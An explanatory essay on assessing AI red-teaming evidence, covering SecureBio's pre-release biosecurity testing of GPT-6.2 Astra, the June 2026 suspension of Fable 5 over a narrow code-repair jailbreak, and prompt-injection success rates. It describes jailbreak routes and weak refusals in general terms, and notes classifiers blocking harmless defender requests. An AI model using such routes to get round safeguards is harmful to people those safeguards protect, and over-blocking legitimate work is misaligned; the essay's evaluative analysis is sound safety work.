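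A recent case shows the value of outside testing and the limits of a re-test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening for dangerous genetic material, whereas earlier models had refused more often.

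On November 6, a week after the preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model, one of which refused every request in the same test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. The variants with full production safeguards had already refused the requests, so customers would probably have had some protection even without the update. Still, SecureBio found a weak layer before release, in time for OpenAI to repair it.

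The perfect score after the repair is weaker evidence than a perfect score on the first attempt would have been, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed. The repair could have improved the model's refusals throughout biology or mainly on this kind of request. Testing new requests on related subjects would show which. Three weeks between first access and release leaves time for one or two rounds of repair and retesting, but little time for a long adaptive search after the last change.

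Developers can make attack discovery rates harder to game by fixing the attackers, the budget and the stopping rule before a campaign starts, and by reporting every campaign instead of only the last. They can do both with their existing attackers, but they need to make a commitment that outsiders can check.

### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

The US government responded to a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. The government's decision did not involve an attack discovery rate. This jailbreak was separate from the disputed one that SecurityWeek reported.

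On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that checked every minute whether Fable 5 was still available, and lost access at 9:59 p.m.

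Anthropic said in its statement that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. The company had received only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique identified a few known, minor vulnerabilities. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

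Katie Moussouris, the security researcher who called Fable 5's behaviour "the model working as intended", read the White House's report on the jailbreak after Anthropic shared it with her. In her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with planted ones. After Fable 5 agreed to fix the code, they manually turned its output, in several steps, into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris argued, and Willison agreed, that defenders do this every day and that nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

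The government's side is harder to reconstruct because most of it came from unnamed sources. The government treated the technique as a way around the safeguards of a model with unusual cyber abilities. In a passage Willison quotes, Axios reported that one option was to make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, though that might not be achievable. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might instead be a change of attitude, so that officials no longer felt dismissed.

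A serious argument against relying on the word "narrow" is that a jailbreak that works on only one task can still do great damage if that task is dangerous. A script that tests whether a patch works, for example, can be close to a script that exploits the unpatched flaw. Anthropic itself blocks Fable 5 from developing exploits. Its draft severity scale, published after the suspension ended, also lets an assessor raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.

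On the published facts, Anthropic's reading is more convincing. The demonstration found old, simple vulnerabilities that attackers could already find with other models, so the jailbreak gave them little or nothing new and would probably get the lowest rating on the draft scale. This judgement relies mainly on statements by Anthropic and Moussouris, who said the company was not paying her. The scale also turns the company's own argument into a general rule, so it will be more credible if governments and competitors adopt it.

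Anthropic later restored Fable 5 with a new classifier against the technique. It also set a larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. To miss fewer harmful cybersecurity requests, the classifiers block many harmless ones, including some from defenders.

Nobody had shown a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it would have passed a rule that required there to be none, but a single demonstrated attack still led to its removal from the market within three days of its release. A low attack success rate can't protect a developer from a government that objects to any successful attack. If one success were enough to remove a model, hardly any useful model could stay on the market, so developers and governments need to agree in advance on which successes matter.

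### Is red teaming weak assurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) surveyed how companies and researchers used the term "red teaming". They found little agreement on the purpose of the testing, the system tested, the testers' resources or the decisions that should follow. They considered red teaming useful, but argued that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to "security theater".

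System cards have since addressed part of this criticism. OpenAI's card for Astra describes the attackers, whether they adapted, what access they had and which safeguards were on. The criticism about decisions still applies, because readers can't tell from the jailbreak results what figure would have stopped the release.

Some critics doubt that a success rate is the right kind of evidence for security. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 with safeguards prevented 89% of prompt injections in a computer-use test. Willison replied that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker can keep using whatever gets through. He also describes later research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge where a text comes from largely by its style. Rewriting the injected text in another style without changing its meaning cut the average attack success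 rate from 61% to 10%. If a change of style can lower the rate that much, a low rate may only show that the testers used the wrong style.

Defenders of red teaming mostly accept that jailbreaks will continue to exist. OpenAI says that any model based on deep learning probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. It treats the model's refusals as one layer of defense, followed by classifiers, account reviews and bans. Anthropic argues that different kinds of testing complement each other, because public bounties produce many varied reports while specialist teams find subtler flaws. On this view, red teaming is useful because it finds problems that developers then fix, as it did with the new Astra jailbreaks and the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra.

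Both sides can be right, because finding flaws is different from certifying that there are none. The disagreement that matters for a release is whether the layers together provide much more assurance than each one alone, which depends on how often the same attack gets past all of them.

OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two will fail on different attacks. OpenAI could show whether this works by publishing how often the same attacks succeed against the refusals alone, the classifiers alone, and both together.
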